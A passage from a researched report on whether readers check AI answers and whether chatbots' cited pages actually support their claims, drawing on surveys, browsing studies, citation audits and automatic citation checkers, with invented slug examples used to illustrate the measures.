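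The exact figures warrant some caution. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another (their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers kept only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect stayed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Searching also doesn't always increase belief. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching, and the average content rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already doubted the videos before searching, which may have affected what they looked for.

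These experiments don't refute lateral reading, because they test only the advice to "search online", which many public campaigns give but which is only part of what fact-checkers do. Nobody taught the participants to scan the results for publishers they had reason to trust, or to look up the site before the story. Aslett and colleagues make the same point, and call the spread of lateral reading lessons an interesting step that needs further testing.

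What people search for probably matters most. The fact-checkers Wineburg and McGrew observed searched for the name of an organization. The participants in these experiments had to decide whether an article's central claim was true, and searching for a claim in its own words tends to find pages that repeat it. Searching for the publisher's name would often have avoided this problem.

Readers who checked only the publisher might also have rejected every true story from an unreliable site. Searching raised people's belief in such stories by 8 to 23 points across the five experiments.

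Still, a student who half remembers lessons in lateral reading may retain only the advice to leave the page and search, and would then do much what these participants did. Supporters of lateral reading would therefore be too quick to dismiss the result by saying that the participants just did it wrong. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to plain searching or to lateral reading lessons, then have both groups judge the same fresh articles, but none of the teaching trials described here did this.

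### When the text has no author to look up

Wineburg and the writer Nadav Ziv argue in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?* (2024) that AI makes the old weakness worse, because young people already judge online content by how it looks and sounds, and a chatbot sounds authoritative even when it is making things up. One of them asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. It replied that an unknown British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier died there. Telling students to be wary of anything that "sounds fishy" would not have helped, because only someone who already knew the history would have noticed the errors.

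Poor design or a strange name sometimes gives a reader reason to doubt an unfamiliar website, though these signs are unreliable. A chatbot writes good and bad answers in the same fluent style, so readers can't use style to tell them apart. Wineburg and Ziv also complain that the sourcing is unclear. They recommend comparing the answer with Wikipedia, where editors have to cite sources for claims and readers can see the editors' arguments on the Talk page.

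Unclear sourcing is a particular problem for lateral reading, which starts with looking up the name of a source. Fact-checkers could look up the College of Pediatricians. An answer without sources gives readers only the name of the company that built the chatbot, and researching OpenAI won't help them check who fired at Lexington. They have to search for the claim itself, which is the kind of searching that misled people in Aslett's experiments. Links give readers names to look up, but readers still have to think of asking who is behind the linked sources.

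Students don't seem to miss the names of sources when an AI answer omits them. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025) describes a pilot study in which students evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. One student wrote approvingly, "It touches on everything you could think of to ask." Wineburg and Ziv believe that even brief teaching makes students more alert to the origins of what they read, but they give no figures.

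In *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, Mah offers teachers a 60-minute lesson that applies lateral reading to chatbots, but reports no classroom results. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have taught people lateral reading and then measured whether they judged AI answers better. The case for using the method on AI answers rests on the website trials and on how similar the two tasks are.

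Studies of other ways to prepare people for AI give some reason for caution. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. All the students then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's help, and half of its recommendations were wrong. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce this. Math puzzles offer no sources to look up, so the study tested general warnings, not lateral reading.

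Letting an AI do the checking may not teach readers to check for themselves either. Rani (2025) followed 67 people for a month and found that conversations with an AI reduced their false beliefs but did not give them a lasting ability to spot falsehoods on their own.

### What the answer has to do for an untrained reader

Most people who read AI answers will never take six lessons in lateral reading, and many who do will still miss a lot. Designers should therefore assume that readers can open a link, recognize some well-known publishers and type a query, but seldom think to ask who is behind an unfamiliar name. These readers also tend to search with whatever words are on the screen.

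Advice on the screen can help a little. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* tested a pop-up that recommended lateral reading and click restraint to the general public. People who used these techniques judged scientific content more accurately, especially when they knew little about its source. But they were free to ignore the pop-up, so seeing the advice was only indirectly linked to following it.

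It would be more useful to make the right search easier than the wrong one. If an answer prints the publisher's name next to the claim, the reader at least has something to look up. A link beside the name could search for it in quotation marks and exclude results from the publisher's own website. In the invented slug example, one click might have revealed that *Garden Trials Review* belonged to a company selling coffee grounds, even if the reader knew no search techniques and didn't suspect the journal. Some systems go further and do this background research for the reader.

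If an AI answer repeats a phrase like "engineered famine", a reader who checks it will probably search for the same phrase and find little credible material. The software can be misled before the reader is, if it searches with the user's words and treats the pages it finds as confirmation. An answer about a disputed claim should describe it in ordinary terms that its critics would also use, and tell the reader when the system found little credible material. Google already displays such a warning for some searches.

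Wineburg and Ziv also mention a technique from the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield, asking a chatbot for the evidence for and against a claim instead of a simple answer. This often reveals disagreement among experts. An untrained reader is unlikely to think of asking this way, but the software could present evidence on both sides by default when a question is contested.

Judging whether sources are independent is the hardest step to leave to the reader. Someone who found the thirteen agreeing pages in the slug example would have checked more than most people do, and would understandably feel reassured, even though the pages share an origin. The system therefore needs to trace the pages to that origin and show the reader the result.

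## How often people check AI answers, and why they skip it

A reader who knows how to check an AI answer still has to decide it is worth checking. Most people say they check at least some of the time, but their browsing records show that they rarely open the sources.

### What people say they do

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot or similar system at least once a month. They recruited participants through the polling company YouGov in May 2025. Most (94.7%) said they verified answers some of the time, while 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. Four of the six researchers worked at Meta, which makes one of the chatbots the survey covered.

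The 94.7% covers everyone between "never" and "always", from people who check one answer in a hundred to people who check ninety-nine. The survey also asked about seven kinds of checking, some as informal as discussing the topic with a friend. Respondents rated their agreement with various statements on what appears to be a five-point scale. They averaged 3.41 for often double-checking answers and 3.10 for assuming that answers are accurate unless proven otherwise, which is nearly the opposite habit.

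Checking sounds responsible, so people may also overstate how much they do it, as the civics students in Brodsky's study apparently did.

Ipsos, another polling company, asked UK users a narrower question for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. Publishers lose visitors and income when readers stop at the answer, so the AOP has an interest in showing that few people click. Even so, its figures are much higher than the click rates in browsing records, perhaps because people were predicting their own behaviour.

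### What their browsers record

Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Participants made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of their visits to results pages that included a summary.

People also clicked ordinary search results less often when there was a summary, on 8% of visits compared with 15%. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one. The type of question might explain these differences, because Google shows summaries more often for full questions, which may need only a short reply. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The differences remained after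 they controlled for the query's length and form and each user's habits, though they note that such data can't show that the summaries caused the differences.

The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three links in a summary, so they missed some. But if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted any click on it as a click in the summary. They also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, and some of the links may have changed by then.

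These records are more than a year old, but Montti (2026), in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, reports that a newer study tracking over 1,000 users also found fewer clicks. Eddy reports that 59% of US adults said in August 2026 that they saw summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025.

ChatGPT users rarely visit other websites from their conversations. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) analyzed browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT made no such visit. In July 2025, when the researchers could also count individual messages, 1.3% of messages were followed by a visit.

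The comparison with Google is weak evidence of how often people check answers, because people often have to click a search result to get what they want. ChatGPT also answers some questions without searching the web, which may leave the user with no source to open.

Clicks on references were uncommon even when researchers asked people to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine chatbots assigned questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall. The students had to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but the instructions did not mention references. The researchers recorded how often students clicked a reference or hovered over it with the cursor, which opens a preview in many chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

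The students were still mostly satisfied, and most of the average ratings were above 4 out of 5. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. Twelve students are too few to rank nine chatbots, and some probably already knew why leaves change color. But they had an explicit reason to check the sources and usually didn't open them.

Researchers at the Technion, an Israeli university, observed 30 adults over video calls in the summer of 2023. The participants researched questions such as whether a detox diet was safe, using both Google and Bing Chat, an early chatbot that cited web pages. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) report that half of the participants opened Bing Chat's sources to check its answers. The researchers think the setting, with someone watching, made people try harder than usual.

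The table shows how much the result depends on what the researchers count.

| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Users who say they check some answers, but not all | 94.7% |
| Dabran-Zivan and colleagues | People who opened cited sources while researchers watched | About 50% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users who say they would click a media link | 26% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Rate of clicking ChatGPT's references when judging accuracy | About 12% |
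| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT sessions with a recorded visit to an outside site | 5.4% |
| Pew Research Center | Visits to pages with an AI summary that led to a click on its sources | 1% |

The first and last figures can both be right. Someone who reads 100 AI answers in a month and opens a source for one can truthfully say they sometimes check, even though their browsing records would show 99 answers without a click.

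### What a missing click can mean

Some of the best ways to check an answer, such as looking for more information online, don't involve clicking its links. Looking for more information was among the most common methods in the survey by Warren and colleagues, and fact-checkers do it too. If Checker C had read an AI summary and then looked up the College of Pediatricians on Google, Pew Research Center would have put him in the category "continuing to search Google", along with everyone who had only thought of another question.

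Other people ask a second chatbot. For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the United States and India who follow the news and use chatbots every week. Comparing two chatbots seemed to be their most common way of verifying an answer, although it was among the least common in the YouGov survey. Asking both is still an attempt to check, but their agreement is weak corroboration because they may rely on the same pages.

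Some readers don't need to check, because they recognize the answer. Someone who has forgotten the name of a film's director may know it as soon as they see it. Others put off checking. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work, without telling them the study was about verification. Six postponed checks until they needed the information for something like a thesis or a dataset.

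It is hard to tell how far separate searches make up for the missing clicks. Shi and colleagues found that households searched more on Google, Bing and Yahoo in the first four weeks after they began using ChatGPT regularly, but after 20 to 30 weeks they searched about 39% less than before they started. The decline suggests that they didn't routinely search to confirm what ChatGPT said. But ChatGPT also replaced some of their searches, so confirming searches could have increased while the total fell.

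Click counts can also overstate how often people check answers, because people also follow links to buy things, use online tools or read more about a subject. About a quarter of the visits from ChatGPT that Shi and colleagues could classify landed on a homepage, which is seldom the place to verify a particular claim.

Nobody knows how often people check AI answers by any method, but the records show that readers seldom open the cited pages. Most readers will therefore get from a citation only what appears on the screen, so a format that protects them only if they follow the links will protect few of them.

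### Why readers skip the check

The simplest reason people skip checking is the effort it takes. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they would probably not check a source when in a rush, because "I would have to do extra work". The Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews by Northwestern University researchers with 20 people who got news from AI. According to Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, the interviewees knew the answers were imperfect but found them so convenient that "the trade-off is worth it".

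Most users know that chatbots make mistakes. In the YouGov survey, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate information from one in the previous 30 days. Well over half of the people CNTI interviewed remembered getting at least one wrong answer, and they kept using chatbots. Most users would therefore learn nothing new from a general warning that AI can be wrong.

Checking can also be more work than it looks. One of the academic researchers searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase from ChatGPT's summary, and found nothing. The researcher found the passage only after dropping the word "theory". Others gave up on searching for phrases because the chatbot had reworded the source, or because they couldn't remember its exact words. Some links led to the wrong page, and one researcher received invented references in a convincing academic format.

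People are more willing to check an answer when it conflicts with what they believe. Many of the people CNTI interviewed checked only if something felt wrong. This is sensible for experts, whose suspicions are often right. But readers who do this miss errors that agree with what they already think, and newcomers to a subject may not know enough to be suspicious. Visani Scozzi and colleagues found that researchers who were new to a topic often didn't verify at all. One came across an unfamiliar method and said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful".

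Readers don't always check fairly when information conflicts with their beliefs. One participant in the Technion study, a medical secretary, opposed giving Ritalin to children. She read on an official health website that American doctors recommended it from the age of four, and dismissed the article as unconvincing. She then asked Bing Chat about Ritalin's side effects and concluded that she had been right. Although she had used two systems and looked at an expert source, asking about side effects was very unlikely to change her mind.

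High stakes were another reason to check, named by 38.9% of the YouGov respondents. People interviewed by CNTI confirmed information about their legal rights with government websites or law firms. One American relied fully on chatbots only for things they didn't care much about. The academic researchers made similar distinctions within a single task. One of them noticed that ChatGPT had named the wrong version of an AI model in its summary of a paper, but let it pass because "it amounts to the same thing". The same person did check where the paper's data came from, because that was the point of reading it.

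Checking an AI answer can seem unnecessary when it cites a well-known source. The people in the Northwestern interviews scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking. Some called this "a transitive property", meaning that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an AI that cited it. They assumed that the trusted source contained the claim, but the chatbot may have changed what the source published.

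Many of the people CNTI interviewed made the same assumption because they imagined that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to. One American felt no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". The historians who trusted the College of Pediatricians because of its footnotes reasoned similarly. The presence of a link can reassure readers enough that none of them open it.

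The Technion participants were more careful with Google than with Bing Chat. When they used Google, 23 of the 30 went to sources such as the health ministry or academic articles, even when these weren't the first results. Twelve judged Bing Chat by the names of the sites it cited. Those who opened the sources wanted to see whether the summary matched them, and none investigated who was behind a site. One participant said, "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave."

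Distrust doesn't necessarily make people click either, because someone who has already decided what to think of a source has little reason to open it. Reeves reports that about a third of users felt no need to click when they completely distrusted a source, and about the same share felt no need when they completely trusted it.

Readers also check less when earlier answers turn out to be right. One academic researcher confirmed a quotation that ChatGPT had given and then accepted the next two without checking. In the Ipsos study, about a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Habit could explain the difference, but the daily users may also have been more easily satisfied to begin with.

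A single successful check is weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable. If a reader thinks a chatbot is equally likely to get 2% or 20% of its quotations wrong, the expected error rate is 11%. Finding one correct quotation should lower that estimate only to about 10%.

### When a check is worth making

Several of these reasons fit a simple rule. Checking an answer pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

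Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss if the reader misses it, and *c* is the time and effort a check takes. The left side is the expected loss a check would prevent.

In this invented example, a reader values their time at $20 an hour and takes three minutes to check a claim, so the cost of checking, *c*, is $1. One answer in ten is wrong, and a check reveals 60% of errors. If bad advice about slugs would cost the reader $10 in lettuces, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × $10, or 60 cents, which is less than it costs. If a wrong answer about refunds would lose them a $100 train fare, a check saves an average of $6 and is well worth making.

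Checking every claim in an answer about slugs that makes ten factual claims would take half an hour. Most gardeners wouldn't want to spend that long on it, so a reader who skips the check isn't being careless.

The rule also fits what people said in the interviews. They raise their estimate of *p* when an answer contradicts their beliefs and lower it when the answer cites CNN. High stakes raise *L*, and being in a rush raises *c*. Postponing a check can be reasonable too, because an error does a researcher little harm until it gets into a paper, and much of what researchers read never does. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that people who postpone a check may never do it.

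But a reader has to guess these quantities, and the guesses can be badly wrong. Readers can't judge *p* from how fluently a chatbot writes. The value of *d* depends on the kind of error and the kind of check. For example, opening the link would reveal that an article's figure was for copper tape and not for coffee grounds, but probably not that the journal's publisher sells coffee grounds.

### Why people check less as answers improve

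If a chatbot becomes more accurate, *p* falls and fewer checks are worth making. The next table extends the example to 1,000 answers, each with $100 at stake. It assumes the reader checks every answer if checking is worthwhile and none otherwise.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Average saving per check | Does a $1 check pay? | Wrong answers | Errors the reader misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.00 | Yes | 100 | 40 |
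| 2% | $1.20 | Yes | 20 | 8 |
| 1.5% | $0.90 | No | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5% | $0.30 | No | 5 | 5 |

When the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, the reader stops checking, so the number of errors they miss rises from 8 to 15. They still save $300 overall, because their total cost falls from $1,800 ($1,000 for checks and $800 from missed errors) to $1,500, all from missed errors. Real readers don't calculate like this and would probably cut back more gradually, but they have the same incentive to check less as errors become rarer.

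The case for checking is weaker still if a check can mislead. In Aslett's experiments, some people who had correctly rejected a false article believed it after searching, and a search could also turn someone against a correct answer. If a search does this with probability *f* and costs the reader *M*, a check is worthwhile only when *pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fM*. If *f* is 1%, *M* is $50 and the error rate is 2%, the risk of being misled adds 49 cents to the cost of a check, which then exceeds a saving of $1.20. Even a small *f* matters when most answers are right, because nearly all checks are then of correct answers.

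The remaining errors still matter because *L* includes only the reader's own loss, and a reader who repeats a false claim passes some of the harm on to other people. In the YouGov survey, only 52.2% gave accuracy before sharing as a reason for checking. An error rate of 1.5% would also mean 15 million wrong answers in every billion, and few of them would be noticed if each reader reasonably skipped the check.

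Average accuracy can also mislead a reader about a particular answer. A chatbot may be nearly perfect on everyday questions and much worse on obscure ones. Someone who has found it reliable for a hundred recipes may skip the check out of habit when asking about a rare drug interaction, where both *p* and *L* are much higher. Some current products are also not close to the lower rows of the table. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that the cited sources did not support one claim in nine, although an unsupported claim may still be true.

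Designers can encourage checking by making it faster. They can't do much about the stakes, and more accurate answers give readers less reason to check. If 1% of answers are wrong and a check reveals 60% of errors, a decision worth $100 justifies spending up to 60 cents on a check, or 108 seconds of this reader's time. A $10 decision justifies about 11 seconds. That is too short to open a long report and find the right sentence, but it may be long enough to read a passage shown beside the claim. Experiments discussed later show that readers open evidence far more often when it is on the same screen.

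## Whether the cited page supports the sentence

Readers who open so few links depend on the system to cite pages that support its sentences. Researchers test this by splitting answers into sentences or single claims and comparing each one with the pages it cites.

### Measuring citation support

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures. Citation recall measures what share of the sentences that need evidence are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision measures what share of the citations support their sentence. Low recall leaves many claims without full support, and low precision sends readers to pages that don't support the sentence they are checking.

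Their rules require evidence for nearly every sentence about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may be new to another. Questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself are exempt. A sentence passes if an ordinary listener would accept it when it begins with "According to these pages".

Some citations support only part of a sentence. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. Both citations count towards precision, because only the two pages together support the whole sentence.

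This invented answer about slugs has five sentences and five citations, labelled A to E.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slugs feed mostly at night. | A: the same statement | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Copper tape and beer traps both protect lettuce. | B: evidence for the tape only; C: evidence for the traps only | Yes, by B and C together | 2 of 2 |
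| In a 2025 trial, coffee grounds halved losses. | D: the halving, but for copper tape; E: plans for the trial, without results | No | 0 of 2 |
| Fresh grounds can stunt seedlings. | No citation | No | None |
| Would you like a list of plants that slugs avoid? | No citation | Needs no evidence | None |

Four sentences need evidence and two have full support, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two by taking their harmonic mean, which is about 55% here.

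A system can improve either number without helping the reader. If it deleted citations D and E, precision would rise to 100%, but the claim about coffee grounds would be no better supported. If it cited hundreds of pages after every sentence, recall would probably rise, but precision would fall sharply. The rule for partial support can also lower precision when the sources improve. Adding a page that covers both copper tape and beer traps would give the reader a better source, but precision would fall from 60% to 33% because B and C would no longer count.

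Liu and colleagues had 34 people apply these measures to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less precise citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that systems which copied closely from their sources cited them accurately but often included irrelevant material. These figures are out of date because the systems have since changed.

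### What the 2025 and 2026 audits found

Petrova's figure for Google, one unsupported claim in nine, comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split the overviews into claims and compared 98,020 of them with the pages each overview cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. For 7.0%, no cited page contained the claim. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

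The 11% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers did not collect the text of posts and videos on social platforms, which many overviews cite. If those posts and videos supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers fetched the pages.

The average overview made about 13 claims, so even with a low error rate per claim, about 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. This matters when comparing the study with audits that count whole answers, such as the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In that audit, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers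 Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

Three other audits checked individual statements or citations. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also tested the companies' models. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write long research reports. All three audits used AI models to judge whether the cited pages supported the statements.

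| Audit | What it compared | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claims in AI Overviews, with any page the overview cited | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews on health, with the pages cited for them | About 57% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claims in reports by leading models, with the page cited for each | 39–77% |
| *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* | Claims in chatbot answers, with the citation right after them | 30–46% |

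The first two audits tested the same product about five months apart. The subject doesn't explain the difference in their results, because Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims. The health questions in the later audit were long and often complicated, but support was only slightly better for the simplest ones (52%, against 46% for the most complex, before correcting for the checker's errors). A more likely reason is that Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. The chatbot audit found that many claims without support in the nearest citation had it in another page cited in the same answer. This remains a guess, because nobody has scored the same answers against both the nearest citation and all the cited pages.

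A reader who clicks the link beside a sentence applies the stricter test. If the supporting page is three links further down, the reader will probably conclude that the evidence doesn't exist. In the chatbot audit, a further 14% to 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite.

Uncited claims lower recall further. In the health audit, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. If we count those as unsupported and exclude statements whose cited pages the researchers couldn't fully read, citation recall is only about 40%.

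Onweller and colleagues found that the cited page supported 77% of the claims from Claude Opus 4.5, 49% from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48% from GPT-5.4. When the researchers raised the limit on search steps from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores may be low partly because the researchers treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it.

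### How a reader would notice each failure

A dead link is the easiest failure to notice, because the reader gets an error page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten AI systems, most of them from 2025, and found that 5% to 18% were dead. To separate pages that had disappeared from pages that never existed, they searched the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, for old copies. They found none for 3% to 13% of the links and classed these as invented, though a few may have been real because the archive is incomplete. Invented links seem to be rarer now, at 1% to 2% in the audit of chatbot conversations.

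Software can find dead links without understanding the page, so AI systems should run this check rather than leave it to the reader. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, and the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed, so the system has to act on the test results.

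A citation error is harder to notice when the cited page is real and on the right topic but lacks the claim. One answer that Liu and colleagues collected from Bing Chat or one of its rivals credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The cited NASA page instead reported that researchers had used the telescope to confirm that such a planet existed. In the health audit, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. Google's answer included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

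To find this failure, a reader has to confirm that support for the sentence is missing, which can mean reading the whole page. A glance will usually reassure the reader. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, over 94% of links from leading models worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found the same pattern in biomedical answers by three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of 4,649 citations to real papers or trials, 37% supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% pointed to the wrong paper.

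One cause is that systems cite pages they haven't opened. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, about facts that had recently changed. In 54% of the cases where it searched, it answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening a page. Across seven model setups given the same search results, the cited page contradicted 6.4% of answers when the model had read only extracts, and 2.3% when it had opened the page it cited. Opening a page doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model and found that whether it attached a citation was separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

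A page may also contain a weaker version of the claim. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in the risk of heart disease. The source reports reductions of up to 50% in some studies and adds that results vary. A reader who opens this page will find exercise, heart disease and 50% in one sentence, and may well stop checking. This quick check can leave the reader more confident in a claim that is too strong.

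Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured such overstatement in some of the newest models audited. They took the main conclusions from research reports, gathered evidence for and against each one from the cited pages, and had a model score the mismatch between conclusion and evidence from 1 to 5. On the largest set of questions, 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, the level the researchers considered materially misleading. The figure was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The scores involve a good deal of judgment, and a human scorer agreed with the scoring model on only 62% of the conclusions it put at 3 or above. Overstatement was greater when a question asked which of two approaches was better, perhaps because answering it meant picking a winner.

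Here too, the systems opened few of the pages they cited (19% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 2% for Claude Sonnet 5). The researchers then gave both models the full text of the cited pages and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the full text nor the instructions alone reduced the share nearly as much.

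The last kind of failure is a claim that combines two pages when neither states it. Combining pages is fine in the cycling example because the sentence only lists two separate findings. But suppose one page reports that copper tape halves slug damage, another reports that beer traps halve it, and an answer concludes that using both cuts damage by three quarters. That might be true, or both methods might stop the same slugs, and neither trial tested them together.

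A reader can open every cited link, find every figure and still miss an error in how the answer combines them. Singha Roy and colleagues found an example in a report on making AI models cheaper to run. Its sources showed that each of three techniques could cut costs in some settings. The report concluded that all three together would keep a very large model fast, but none of the sources had tested this. To notice the error, the reader has to check whether any source supports the whole claim. An answer could make that easier by marking such sentences as the system's own inference and showing which part came from which page.

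### How systems check their own citations

An automatic citation checker follows the same steps as a careful reader. It first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact, and replaces words like "it" with the name they refer to, so that each claim makes sense alone. Haan's system also removes attributions, so "Smith and colleagues found that exercise reduces risk by 30%" becomes "Exercise reduces risk by 30%".

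The checker then fetches the cited page and looks for the source passage. Haan's system cuts the document into overlapping pieces of 512 characters. It searches them by meaning and by exact words, since either method alone can miss a passage, and ranks the results by how well they fit the claim. A language model compares the best passages with the claim and returns a verdict of supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, along with its reasons and the passages it used. The system can then keep the claim, weaken it, look for another source, flag it for the reader or drop it.

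Errors can enter at the first step, when software splits the text into claims. Xu and colleagues had people check this step on 100 overviews. Only 1.7% of the extracted claims were faulty, but the software had missed 17% of the facts in the text, so later checks would not catch errors in those facts.

Fetching can also fail, because some websites block automated visitors and others change. In the health audit, 10.9% of statements stayed unresolved because the checker couldn't read at least one cited page and found no support in the rest. A passage that matches the claim may also be qualified ten pages later. To catch such qualifications, Singha Roy and colleagues searched every source twice, once for evidence that supported the claim and once for evidence that limited or contradicted it.

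The judging step has had the most testing. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a long report on 25 topics, after planting errors in about 60% of the report's cited claims. The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors, such as half-truths, and nearly all of the bluntest, such as claims that stated the opposite of the truth. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the good citations. More expensive models were not reliably better. The test used a single report in which fewer than one citation in five was good, so the rates could differ on ordinary answers.

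The checker in the health audit was similarly strict. In a test on 100 statements, it rejected 16 of the 67 that people judged supported. The checker that Xu and colleagues used did better, agreeing with people on 98 of 100 claims and overstating the support for the other two.

A strict checker makes an audit look worse than the answers really are. If *t* is the true share of supported claims, and the checker accepts a share *s* of the supported ones and a share *e* of the unsupported ones, the audit will report *ts* + (1 − *t*)*e*. Turning this around gives

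*t* = (reported share − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

Suppose the model judging GPT-5.4's reports accepted 70% of good citations and 5% of bad ones, which is within the range that Leung and colleagues found. The true share of supported claims would then be about 66%, rather than the reported 48%, which would still leave about a third unsupported. A similar correction raised the estimate in the health audit from 47% to 57%.

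False alarms also limit what a product can do with the verdicts. Suppose an answer engine makes 100 claims, 90 of them supported. A checker that catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 20% of the supported ones will flag 9 unsupported claims and 18 supported ones. If the system drops all 27, 72 of the remaining 73 claims are supported, but the reader loses 18 supported claims. If it shows them with warnings instead, two in three warnings are false, and readers may learn to ignore them. A better design would have the system search again or open the full page when the checker rejects a claim, and warn the reader only if it still finds no support.

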